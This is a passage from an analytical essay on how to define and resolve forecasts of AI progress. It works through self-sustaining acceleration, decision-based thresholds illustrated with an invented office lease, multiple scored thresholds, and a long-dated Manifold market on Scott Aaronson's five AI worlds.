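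The line is also hard to observe. Developers keep buying more computing power and hiring more researchers, so progress could accelerate without any feedback from AI. A clean test would hold both constant for a year or two, which no leading developer is likely to do voluntarily. Defining the line is difficult too. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. METR defined this by the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, but some participants still seemed to understand the term differently.

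The point at which AI sustains its own acceleration wouldn't be a boundary for a stall, even if researchers could observe it. AI improved for decades without reaching that point, so failing to reach it is compatible with steady progress. It is more useful for deciding which causes of a stall remain possible. Once AI research passes it, progress could continue on the computers that developers already own, even if investors lose patience. A government could still stop progress by switching those computers off.

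### Lines drawn by decisions

The other candidate for a boundary is the point at which somebody would make a different decision. Lifland and colleagues define their automated coder this way, by whether a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers or its AI coding tools. The definition is natural because it reflects what the AI is worth to the company. But a decision that people actually have to make works better, because no company is likely to face that choice, and even someone who could see the whole future might have nothing to observe.

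Suppose a company is deciding whether to sign a long lease on an office for its customer service staff. (The figures are invented.) The lease saves $2 million if all the staff stay, compared with renting year by year. If AI takes over a share *s* of the complaints, the company needs less space, and the lease is worth:

$2 million − $8 million × *s*

This is zero when *s* is 25%, so the company should sign only if AI will handle less than a quarter of the complaints.

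The company's 25% boundary follows from the cost of the lease, so it isn't arbitrary. Given that boundary, the panel's three scenarios are poorly suited to this decision, because AI can resolve most complaints even in the slow one. If the company uses AI as fully as it can, it would regret the lease in all three.

The sorites paradox causes little trouble here, because it is hard to say which side of the line the world is on only when being wrong costs very little. The company gains $80,000 at 24% and loses $80,000 at 26%. For some other decisions the exact line matters a great deal, as when a dam fails if the water is one centimetre too high.

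Sometimes people who ask for a boundary need an expected value instead. The company has to decide on the lease before it knows what share of complaints AI will handle. If it gives a 60% chance that AI will handle 10% and a 40% chance that it will handle 70%, the expected share is 34%, and the lease loses $720,000 on average. The company should refuse, even though AI will probably stay below the 25% line, because the decision depends on how far past the line AI might go as well as on the chance that it crosses it.

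The main weakness of decision-based lines is that each decision has its own line. A robot manufacturer would draw the line in a different place from the company with the lease, and both lines could move if rents or wages changed. An optimist and a sceptic who want to settle an argument about AI in general would have to agree on whose decision counts.

Some decisions also depend more on the effects of AI than on its abilities. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast its capabilities will advance. But Karger and colleagues found that, in long-run forecasts, their experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Two ministers could therefore agree that AI will reach the rapid scenario by 2030 and still disagree about whether to pay for retraining. For them, a boundary based on employment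 would be more useful than one based on what AI can do.

### One line, several lines or later judges

A single line is easy to remember and settles a bet, but a small difference near it can change the whole result. Several lines reduce the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for METR's best 50% horizon at the end of 2030. (They are invented.)

| Horizon of at least | Probability | Brier score if the result is 160 hours | Brier score if it is 170 hours |
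| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours | 85% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 167 hours | 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 hours | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.14 | 0.07 |

A forecaster with only the 167-hour line would score 0.36 or 0.16, depending on a ten-hour difference that hardly matters. With three lines, the gap between the average scores shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.07, and it would shrink further with more lines. Several lines also distinguish a stall at 20 hours from a near miss at 160, which a single line can't do. The institute's author defended the panel similarly, calling its questions a portfolio in which some are easy to score and others give a fuller picture.

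Boundaries set in advance can still leave out whatever turns out to matter. People who judge the outcome afterward can take surprises into account, as the recession committee does, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the events, as Ana and Ben did. Judges may also change their standards, much as the British government's slow scenario came to include more capable AI.

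An extreme example is Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a market on the five worlds that Aaronson and Barak described. The site's moderators are supposed to settle it in 2150 according to their opinions. One copy of the page shows AI-Fizzle, the world in which AI progress stalls, at 10%. The two worlds in which AI does the most good are at 38% (benevolent, godlike AI) and 36% (a revolution like the industrial one).

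It is hard to know what the 10% measures. At a return of 5% a year, a prize of $100 in 2150 is worth about 24 cents today, so almost nobody would trade for the final payout. Manifold uses play money, but its traders also have better uses for it. When one trader asked what the point of betting was, another answered that the price might rise. The price may therefore reflect what traders expect other traders to think over the next few years. One of the five worlds is also human extinction, and a bet on it could never be collected because no moderators would be left to pay out.

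The market's creator thought 2050, the date used in a similar Metaculus question, might be too early for a correct answer, though both 2050 and 2150 were too late for anyone seeking a profit. Waiting doesn't make the categories clearer. One trader asked whether a world war that ended AI research would count as AI-Fizzle, and the page shows no answer. Moderators in 2150 will know whether such a war happened, but they will still have to guess what the category meant in the 2020s.

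Forecasters could use published measurements to settle most of the boundaries and use judges only for disputes that the measurements can't resolve. They could also give the judges a few hypothetical cases at the start, including one in which a war stops the research. If the judges can't agree on those cases, the forecasters should rewrite the criterion before anyone bets on it.
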